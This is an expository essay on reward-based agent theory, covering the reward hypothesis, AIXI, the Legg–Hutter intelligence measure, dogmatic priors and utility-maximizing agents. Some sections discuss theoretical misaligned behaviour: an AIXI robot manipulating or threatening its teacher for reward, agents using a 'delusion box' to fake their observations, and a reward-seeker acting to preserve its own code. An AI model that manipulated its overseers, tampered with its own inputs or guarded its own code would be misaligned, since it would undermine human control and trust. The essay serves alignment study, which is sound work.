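Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004, holds that we can understand every goal or purpose as an attempt to maximize the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and "scalar" means it is a single number.

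In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot learning to escape from a maze loses a point for every step it spends inside, which encourages it to leave quickly. In another, a chess program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They advise against also rewarding the program for taking pieces, because it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. The reward should specify what the agent is to achieve but not how. PDDL's designers left advice out of their planning language for a similar reason.

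Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that it is true if a goal is just a particular policy that picks one action in each state, because the designer can give the agent +1 for taking that action and −1 for any other. But the designer must already have worked out the right action for every state, so the agent has nothing left to discover about how to reach the goal.

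### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who tries to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. The rewards must be Markov, so they can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Alice may define her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of definition, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

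Their simplest example is a grid on which Alice wants Bob to "always move the same direction". The state is Bob's position, and four policies are acceptable: always moving north, south, east or west. Suppose Alice finds rewards that make all four policies optimal wherever Bob starts. Then all four moves are equally good on every square. Bob could go north from one square and east from the next without losing any reward, so the zigzag paths that Alice wanted to rule out are also optimal.

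*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies must itself be optimal. The paper adds that no Markov reward can make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If that mixture is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too.

Alice can solve the problem on the grid by including Bob's last direction in the state and giving him a point each time he repeats it. Reward can therefore express her goal, but the state has to contain whatever the goal is about, much as a planner needs the word "red" in its vocabulary before anyone can ask it for a red block.

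Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any reward would make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The failures therefore also occur in tasks that weren't designed to produce them. The results are weaker evidence about practical tasks, since people rarely want a random set of policies.

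Another result matters more for the separation of knowledge from goals. For some tasks, Alice can find a reward that works in one environment and a different reward that works in another, but no single reward that works in both. She then has to know which environment Bob is in before she can tell him what she wants. This is partly because a policy specifies actions rather than outcomes. "Turn left at the junction" gets people to the station only in towns where the station is on the left. When Alice states her task as a list of policies, she has already mixed some knowledge of the world into it.

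### Five axioms for goals

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define a goal as a preference among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries over histories. The environment limits which histories can happen but is not part of the goal's definition. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms, the first four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern.

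| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Finding two careers impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea |
| Independence | Mixing two options with a third, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference | Earning as much as possible within a limit on average energy use |
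| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of death, however small, for an extra pound |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1 | Always moving in the same direction |

Given only the first four axioms, the hypothesis is trivially true if rewards can depend on the whole history. The preference then has a utility function over histories, and the designer can make each step's reward equal to the change in utility it causes. If a step takes a history's utility from 5 to 7, the reward is 2. But calculating such a reward may require a complete memory of everything that has happened. The fifth axiom guarantees that the latest step is enough:

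u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here u is utility, t is a single step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Alice's preferences in the grid task violate this axiom. She wants Bob to go north rather than east from a certain square if he reached it from the south, but east rather than north if he reached it from the west. The earlier step reverses her preference between the same two continuations, which the axiom doesn't allow, because multiplying a preference by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken or remove it but not reverse it.

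Completeness is one of the easier axioms to dispute. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values that resist comparison, such as happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. Someone who thought a career in law exactly as good as one in music would choose law for an extra £10 a year. Many people torn between the two would not, which suggests they never judged them equal. A reward function has to rank the careers anyway. The agent must choose something, but the ranking then contains a judgement that the person whose goal it represents never made.

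Independence can fail even when every option has a clear value. Bowling and colleagues show this for agents that maximize one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximize fares while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. It can run a short route, run a long route or stay in the garage with the heating on.

| Plan | Average fares | Average energy | Within the limit? |
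|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Long route | 10 | 12 | No |
| Coin toss between short route and garage | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Coin toss between long route and garage | 5 | 8 | Yes |

The company prefers the short route to the long one because the long one breaks the energy limit, but it prefers the long route when either route comes with an equal chance of staying in the garage instead. The designer can't reproduce these preferences by deducting a fixed number of points for each unit of energy. A deduction of more than 1 point favours the short route in both comparisons, and one of less than 1 point favours the long route in both. The company's preferences are sensible if it has a fixed energy allowance. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the company should care about what energy costs instead, in which case a fixed deduction would be right.

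Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also mention the economist Maurice Allais's counterexample to independence. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from both, so the switch violates independence. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. This response works if the people in Allais's example are making a mistake, but not if they reasonably care about avoiding the regret of giving up a guaranteed million and getting nothing.

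Designers who reject an axiom can use several reward numbers instead of one. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that rewards with several dimensions can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Bowling and colleagues point out, however, that the resulting preferences violate at least one of the axioms.

### Rewards that come from inside the agent

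An animal's rewards come from its own brain rather than from an outside designer, even when they are responses to something external, such as food. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain such rewards by evolution. They start with a fitness function, which corresponds to an animal's reproductive success, and look for the reward function that gives the highest fitness to an agent that learns from it. The best reward function can differ from the fitness function. Even in simple problems, they found a range of reward functions that worked better than rewarding the agent only for the task itself.

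A limited agent may need extra rewards to reach its goal. Suppose an animal can plan only three steps ahead and the nearest food is five steps away. If only food is rewarding, every plan it can consider looks equally worthless. If new places are also slightly rewarding, it will explore and sooner or later come within three steps of the food. An agent that knew where the food was and could plan far enough ahead would not need the extra reward. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, therefore treats the choice of an agent's internal rewards as a separate design problem, in which the designer looks for the rewards that best serve the designer's goals.

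A reward for exploring gives an animal some information about how to find food, but if the reward is too large, the animal may keep exploring when it should eat. The right size depends on how far ahead the animal can plan and how food is distributed in its territory. The reward function therefore contains some knowledge of the world as well as a goal. This conflicts with the textbook's advice about chess, even though Barto helped to write both the textbook and this account of reward.

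The two accounts disagree less about where reward is located if the agent is defined as only the learning part of the animal's brain. That part cannot make hunger feel pleasant at will, so reward is inside the animal but outside the agent, as Sutton and Barto's rule requires.

### Three dogmas

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call the reward hypothesis one of three "dogmas" of reinforcement learning, although they think the word is unfair because Sutton offered the idea as a hypothesis. They want researchers to treat it with more care and to consider other ways of describing goals. They would abandon the other two dogmas, one of which treats learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. They would rather study agents that keep adapting.

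The remaining dogma is the field's focus on environments at the expense of agents. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. An MDP describes the problem and keeps the chances of reaching each state separate from the rewards, but the agent that solves it may not keep them separate.

For instance, some agents store only an "action value" for each action in each state, which is the total reward they expect if they take that action and then act as well as possible. The textbook chapter explains that an agent with the correct action values can choose the best action without knowing anything about the environment's dynamics. With the rewards in the first row of the can-collecting robot's table, its action values when the battery is low are 12.4 for recharging, 12.2 for waiting and 11.3 for searching. The ambiguity between probability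 and utility arises again in these stored values. An engineer can't tell from them how likely the robot considers a flat battery, because a 50% chance with a penalty of 3 gives the same values as a 25% chance with a penalty of about 6.8.

How a robot stores what it has learned also affects how easily its goal can be swapped. If the designer removes the penalty for rescues, a robot that stores its estimates of the battery and the rewards separately can recalculate its action values and start searching on a low battery. A robot that stores only the action values will keep recharging until it has relearned them.

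### What the designer chooses and what the agent pursues

In the formalism, the agent's objective is the same whatever reward function the designer chooses. Sutton and Barto write, "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." One robot might earn a point for each can it collects, while another loses a point for each. Formally, they are the same learner with the same final goal, in two environments that reward different behaviour. Collecting cans and avoiding them are instrumental goals.

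If the can counter broke and began adding a point for every minute the robot spent near a radiator, a robot that maximizes reward would learn to stay near the radiator, while one with cans as its final goal would keep collecting them. The reward maximizer would have changed its beliefs about where reward comes from but not its final goal, as one-way updating allows.

The freedom to choose a reward function is therefore not the same as the freedom to choose a final goal. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, normally maximizes the sum of its rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let the user choose AIXI's final goal by replacing that sum with a utility function over the interaction history. They also note that results about the reward hypothesis typically rest on Markov assumptions that don't hold in AIXI's more general setting.

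A trained neural network may differ from the agent in the formalism. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward, so a network that collected cans in training could now pursue reward, cans or something else that usually accompanied them. As long as the counter works, these networks may all behave alike.

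## AIXI and its reward channel

Unlike the can-collecting robot, which has one office to learn about, AIXI is a reinforcement learner meant for any environment that a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because the driver's problem is hard even to define. An agent with complete knowledge of its environment could work through every course of action and take the one that earns the most reward. AIXI lacks this knowledge, so it considers every computable environment at once and gives the simpler ones more weight.

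### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI outputs an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward. AIXI's lifetime is m cycles.

A candidate environment is a program that reads AIXI's actions and prints a percept after each one. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run anything any other computer can. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight.

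The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. AIXI would give both rules some weight, but the shorter one much more.

As the interaction history grows, AIXI discards every program that would have printed something different from what it has actually received. It keeps all the others, however long they are. Then it looks ahead to the end of its lifetime, works out the average total reward that the surviving programs predict for each possible action, and takes the action with the highest average. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole procedure in one line:

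a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a_k, o_k, r_k | The action, observation and reward in the current cycle, k |
| q | A program that might be the environment |
| U(q, a_1…a_m) | What the universal machine U prints when it runs q on AIXI's actions |
| The last sum, with 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The total weight of the programs that print exactly this sequence of percepts |
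| [r_k + … + r_m] | The total reward from now until the end of AIXI's lifetime |
| Each Σ over o and r | An average over the percepts that might come next |
| Each max | AIXI's best action at that point |
| arg max | The action that achieves the highest result |

The averages and maxima alternate because AIXI sees each percept before choosing its next action, so its later actions can depend on what it has learned. The formula needs no extra symbol for chance because, as Hutter notes, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, and the sum already includes those.

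The last sum is the world model, and the bracket is the final goal. They are separate factors, as probability and utility are in the expected-utility formula.

### One unrewarded "left"

Suppose only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 whenever AIXI goes left. The other is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 1 whenever AIXI goes right. Both give a reward of 0 for the other direction, and AIXI has ten cycles remaining.

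The weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI gives the first program a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Whichever way AIXI goes first, it will learn from the result which program is running, and it can then collect a reward in each of the nine remaining cycles. Its expected total reward is therefore 0.8 + 9 = 9.8 if it goes left first and 0.2 + 9 = 9.2 if it goes right first.

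AIXI goes left and receives nothing. The 10-bit program would have paid 1, so AIXI discards it.

| | Probability that left pays | Probability that right pays | Expected total if it goes left now | Expected total if it goes right now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first action | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| After one unrewarded "left" | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

From now on AIXI goes right. Like the reward-maximizing robot with the broken can counter, it has changed its beliefs about what earns reward but not its final goal, because the bracketed term in the formula is the same as before.

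The full AIXI would be less certain, because it also considers longer programs, such as one that withholds the first reward and rewards "left" from then on. Each keeps a small weight until the history contradicts it.

### Reward functions as hypotheses

Like the can-collecting robot, AIXI has to learn what earns reward in the same way it learns any other fact about its environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from researchers at Google DeepMind, describes an environment as a combination of dynamics, which govern what happens, and a reward function. According to the report, AIXI considers "all computable dynamics and reward functions as hypotheses about the world" and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

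World dynamics and reward rules can therefore still be combined freely, but inside the world model. For any computable way the world might work and any computable rule for handing out rewards, there is a program that combines them, and AIXI gives it some weight. But AIXI doesn't treat the two as independent. It initially favors reward rules that depend on things the program has to simulate anyway, because those rules add fewer bits. Suppose a program needs 100 bits to simulate a room with a lamp. A reward rule unrelated to the room might add 20 bits, while a rule that gives a reward whenever the lamp is on can reuse the lamp's code and might add only 5. The second combination then starts out 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as likely as the first.

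Legg and Hutter chose this design because a goal built into the agent would limit it to that goal, and many agents cannot understand a goal stated in words. People train dogs with treats for the same reason. The design also makes the agent flexible. Hutter reports that a working approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. To set it a new task, the programmers connected it to a different game.

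Hutter puts reward in the agent's input because, without it, his model treats agent and environment symmetrically, as two machines exchanging symbols. Eventually people will be the environment, he says, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The formula gives people less authority than that, because it includes the rewards AIXI receives but not the intentions of whoever sends them. In his 2012 overview, Hutter asks whether a robot with an AIXI "brain" would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Under the formula, it would do so whenever it expected this to increase its total reward. AIXI could predict in detail what its teacher wanted and use the prediction only to forecast rewards.

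### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. The measure therefore adds up an agent's performance in every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score. This is expected because the measure descends from an ordering of agents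 that Hutter built around AIXI's equations.

On this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores below a crude program that just remembers which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

To see how the score treats goals, suppose each of the two environments from the last example now gives a reward of 0.1 per correct move, so that ten correct moves total 1. The last column shows each environment's contribution to the score in units of 1/4096. The first environment counts four times as much as the second.

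| Agent | Reward where left pays | Reward where right pays | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns, and maximizes reward | 1 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Always goes left | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Learns, and minimizes reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence weights environments by the length of their shortest programs, regardless of what they reward. If one environment rewards kindness and another rewards cruelty, and their shortest programs are equally long, they count equally, and an agent that refuses to be cruel loses points. Legg and Hutter chose to put goals in the environment and to include every computable reward rule, so the willingness of high-scoring agents to pursue any rewarded task is a result of the definition, not a discovery about intelligence.

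The measure also isn't neutral about an agent's own final goal. The reward minimizer in the bottom row uses the same weights as the maximizer in the top row, discards programs by the same rule and plans equally far ahead. It is just as intelligent in Bostrom's sense of skill at prediction and planning. Yet Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that AIXI's reward-minimizing "twin sister" gets the lowest possible score. An agent that cared only about paperclips would also do badly in environments where paperclips earned no reward and rewards didn't help it make paperclips. The score therefore can't support the orthogonality thesis, because it counts pursuing reward as part of intelligence.

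Genewein and colleagues mention narrowing the set of tasks to those "of current and future human interest". The score would then better fit the everyday meaning of intelligence, but someone would have to decide which tasks interest people. They warn that excluding all other tasks outright would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

### Priors that do the work of goals

The program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe on one universal machine may take 1,000 on another. This matters little for prediction, since changing the machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI fail completely. Hutter had originally expected AIXI to depend only slightly on the machine.

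Unlike a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it predicts, an agent sees only the results of what it does. AIXI explores only if it expects exploring to increase its total reward. Suppose that staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle, and that opening a door has a 0.2 chance of revealing a room that gives 1 per cycle and a 0.8 chance of revealing nothing. If nothing is behind the door, AIXI loses that cycle's 0.5 and goes back to staying put. With ten cycles left, opening the door has an expected reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, compared with 5 for staying put, so AIXI opens it. With three cycles left, the expected reward is 1.4 for opening the door and 1.5 for staying put, so AIXI stays put and never finds out what is behind the door.

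Leike and Hutter exploit this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They pick any policy that a computer could follow, such as "always go left", and define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as AIXI follows the policy. After the first departure, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, an outcome they call "hell". They then choose a machine on which this environment has a very short program, and so a very large weight.

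The person constructing the prior chooses a small number ε, then gives the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2. If ε is 0.1, their probabilities are 10/11 and 1/11. The value of a course of action runs from 0 (no reward ever again) to 1 (full reward in every cycle). Disobeying earns nothing in the hell environment and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If obeying by always going left is worth 0.3, AIXI goes left. Nothing it sees while obeying will change the probabilities, because both hypotheses predict the same percepts for an agent that obeys. AIXI could go left for a million cycles even if going right would have given it more than three times as much reward.

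The results hold under these conditions:

| Policy | Condition | Result for a suitably chosen prior |
|---|---|---|
| Any computable policy | AIXI has followed it so far, and the usual mixture values continuing at more than ε | The policy's next action is the only optimal one |
| Any computable policy | AIXI discounts later rewards so that their total weight is finite | AIXI earns within ε of what the policy earns, in every environment |
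| Any policy at all | AIXI cares about only a fixed number of cycles | The policy is the only optimal one for AIXI's whole lifetime |

Leike and Hutter also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts. Even a dogmatic prior gives every computable environment some weight, so AIXI hasn't ruled out the true environment in advance.

Suppose the policy is "make paperclips". This AIXI's goal is reward, and it makes paperclips because it has a false belief about what happens if it stops. An onlooker who watched it turn down work with higher rewards year after year would naturally conclude that paperclips were its final goal. The umbrella seller's bets were also compatible with many pairs of beliefs and utilities, but here a simple experiment can help distinguish them. If we reduce the reward for paperclips until continuing is worth only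 0.02, and the usual mixture values other work at 0.9, AIXI values stopping at 0.9/11, or about 0.08, and eventually stops. An agent that valued paperclips for their own sake would continue. AIXI's dogma would also disappear if it learned the truth about stopping, so the result doesn't describe an agent that knows everything and still makes paperclips.

Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic machine unnatural, so one might object that nobody would choose it, but they couldn't find a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can each imitate the other with a short translating program. For an ε of 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one. In the other direction, the translator's length depends on how complicated the policy is, so a machine with a simple dogma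 such as "always go left" meets the requirement fairly easily. The same problem also arises in choosing the ordinary machine.

The proposal works better against another construction, the indifference prior. If AIXI has a fixed lifetime of m cycles, it is possible to build a machine on which every program comes in equally weighted versions, with the actions swapped in every possible pattern. For each version that rewards "left" in a given cycle, another rewards "right", so all actions look equally good and AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. But this machine needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, which is a large number if the lifetime is long. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops the computable variant AIXI-tl from acting at all.

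The dependence on the machine also undermines the Legg–Hutter measure. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses an ordinary machine. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. The measure is therefore neutral among tasks only relative to a programming language, and the choice of language determines which tasks count most. Hutter had also defended AIXI as Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, because for each policy some environment rewards exactly the choices it makes.

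More exploration helps a dogmatic agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. With an ε of 0.1, a dogmatic agent would ignore the threat of hell about one time in eleven and discover that the threat was false. But an agent that explores this freely will also test threats that are real. Leike and Hutter point out that one well-studied exploring agent must take actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

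### What AIXI knows

AIXI knows almost nothing about our world at the start, though people sometimes treat it as an agent that knows everything. Hutter says that it would need a teacher at first, or it "would simply run out of battery". It has perfect memory, the ability to work out every consequence of its hypotheses, and a list of hypotheses that includes every computable environment. It learns the rest from experience, and the convergence theorems guarantee only that it will come to predict the results of the actions it takes. It may never learn what other actions would have led to, as with the dogmatic AIXI that never goes to the right.

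AIXI's knowledge is also entirely about percepts. If two hypotheses predict the same observations and rewards for every sequence of actions, the formula adds their weights, and the difference between them does not affect its actions. Like Bostrom's planner, AIXI could predict that people will call cruelty wrong without considering whether they are right. If there are moral facts that would change an agent's goals, AIXI may therefore never learn them.

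No computer can run AIXI exactly. To find the weight of a sequence of percepts, it would have to identify all the programs that print that sequence, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print the next percept. Hutter describes AIXI's actions as "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could print a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, but nobody could be sure when they had settled. AIXI-tl avoids this problem by considering only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps per cycle. Its computing time grows as t × 2^l, and for programs of 100 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰.

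AIXI's hypotheses are all computable but AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues count this among the theory's main shortcomings, since AIXI can't regard itself as part of its environment or recognize another AIXI there. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two machines that share only the tapes on which they write actions and percepts. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot access.

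A robot has no private tape in this sense, because its memory and reward sensor are physical objects that a spilled drink could damage. AIXI's hypotheses can include an environment in which spilling the drink is followed by zero reward, or by no further percepts, which one could interpret as death. But they can't include one in which the spill changes how AIXI chooses, because every later "max" in the formula assumes that AIXI will still be there, maximizing reward as before. According to Genewein and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses part of the problem by extending the theory to agents that are embedded in their environment and can include other universal agents in their hypotheses.

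## Agents with a utility function in place of reward

AIXI's programmers can decide what earns reward, but they cannot give AIXI any final goal except reward. A gardener could reward an AIXI robot for growing healthy tomato plants, for example, but could not make healthy plants its final goal. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argued that this is a serious fault in any reinforcement learner. People don't want reward maximized for its own sake, so a very capable reinforcement learner would often pursue goals that conflict with theirs. According to the summary of this argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), such an agent will alter its environment to get reward whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted.

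Dewey's remedy was to replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, U, of the whole interaction history. He called the result an observation-utility maximizer. Each agent takes the action with the highest score:

| Agent | Score of an action |
|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | Σ_h P(h) × (r_k + … + r_m) |
| Observation-utility maximizer | Σ_h P(h) × U(h) |

Here h is a history of actions and observations up to the agent's last step m, and r_k is the reward in the current step. P(h) is the probability of that history given what has happened so far, assuming the agent takes the action now and chooses as well as it can afterwards. The reward maximizer is the special case in which U is the sum of the rewards in h. With any other U, a number labelled "reward" is another observation, and U need not depend on it.

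### What the utility function has to know

U takes only actions and observations as input, so a U that assigns high utility to healthy tomato plants must estimate their health from camera images and other signals. Dewey therefore requires U to account for how reliable the agent's sensors are and to infer what the agent cannot see, such as the state of a greenhouse in another town. As a result, both P and U contain knowledge of the world.

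Suppose a robot can either water a plant or put it under a lamp, and then sees it once through a camera. Watering leaves the plant healthy with probability 0.7, and the camera shows a healthy plant as green and a sick one as brown. The lamp leaves it healthy with probability only 0.5, but its tint makes 80% of sick plants look green too. The camera shows green under the lamp with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

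Two robots value a healthy plant at 1 and a sick one at 0, and they have the same P, which correctly predicts the images. But the first robot's U scores every green image as a healthy plant, while the second robot's U corrects for the tint. Under the lamp, only 0.5/0.9 of green images, or about 56%, come from a healthy plant.

| | Water | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a green image | 0.7 | 0.9 |
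| Value of a green image to the trusting robot | 1 | 1 |
| Value of a green image to the careful robot | 1 | 0.56 |
| Trusting robot's score | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Careful robot's score | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The trusting robot uses the lamp and the careful one waters the plant. More experience may make the trusting robot better at predicting images, but it won't correct the robot's mistake. The mistake is in U, and one-way updating keeps evidence from changing U. A designer could write a U that checks the rest of the history, for instance by giving green images less credit if the robot has touched a green-looking plant and found it withered. But the designer has to write that rule before the robot starts work.

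We also can't tell from the formula that the trusting robot has made a mistake. We would write the same U for a robot that wanted green images and had no false beliefs. With the umbrella seller, the ambiguity was in how to divide a product into probability and utility. Here that division is fixed, but U still combines a belief about cameras with a goal.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies what happens when an agent can control its own observations. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program, which the box uses to alter the observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The rest of the environment cannot read the program.

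They compare four agents, which plan in the same way but have different utility functions and weight the future differently:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations |
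| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history that it considered improbable, because this rules out more hypotheses | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeker needs to be fairly confident that the box exists. Suppose that in a world with a box, it would get a reward of 0.5 per step without using the box. If the probability of a box is p, using it is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most 0.5p + (1 − p), which assumes that a world without a box always gives the full reward of 1. Using the box is better once p exceeds 2/3, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be that confident.

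The goal-seeker will use the box at a much lower value of p, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If it takes ten steps to reach the goal and three to fake the observations, it will use the box once p exceeds 2^(−7), or 1/128. The agent deludes itself even though it has a utility function in place of reward, because U depends only on observations, so a faked success has the same value as a real one.

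The reward-seeker can leave the rest of its observations unchanged, while the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace theirs and so can no longer observe the environment accurately. This difference matters if the environment can also rewrite an agent's code. A reward-seeker with a box can gain more only by keeping the box working for longer. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

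The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because the box can show it only what it has programmed the box to show. It would learn nothing about the environment behind the box, which is what it is still uncertain about. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence. Most of their results are informal arguments, which they label "statements" rather than theorems. The conclusion also goes further than the results, because an agent that behaves as its designers specified may still not do anything they want. For example, a knowledge-seeker has no reason to keep tomato plants alive unless it can learn something from them.

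Even "learn as much as possible" is hard to write as a utility function. The program *AIXIjs* (2017) runs small versions of these agents in a grid, and one of its demonstrations puts a tile that produces random noise beside the starting point. Agents that seek improbable observations, as Ring and Orseau's does, stop exploring and watch the noise, since every burst is improbable. An agent that values changes in its own probabilities assigns no value to the noise and explores normally. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent eventually learn to act well when the environment contains no randomness, so a designer who tested them only there could easily miss the difference.

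### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard thought knowledge-seeking too specialized a goal for most purposes. He wanted a way to write many different goals without making the agent delude itself, and based his approach on his concern for his own dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy, based on his mental model of them rather than on anything he can currently see or hear. A false picture of happy dogs would not make them happy, so he has a reason not to delude himself.

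His agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z given h and q) × u_q(h, z)

Here q is the model that best explains the history h, and z is a possible sequence of the model's hidden states, such as the plant's health on each day. The agent works out how probable each z is, given what it has seen and done, and averages the utilities using those probabilities. Since it learns q from the whole history, u is still a function of the history, as Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). His proposal is therefore a particular way of writing Dewey's U.

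A robot with Hibbard's kind of utility function would correct the trusting robot's error. Before it learns about the tint, it scores the lamp at 0.9. Once its world model includes the tint, the score falls to 0.5 and the robot waters the plant instead. Its knowledge of the tint is part of the world model, which evidence can change, and u_q still assigns 1 to a healthy plant.

One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent avoids the delusion box. The environment contains a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it is always right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, an average of 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent leaves the box off because it needs accurate observations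 to guess well.

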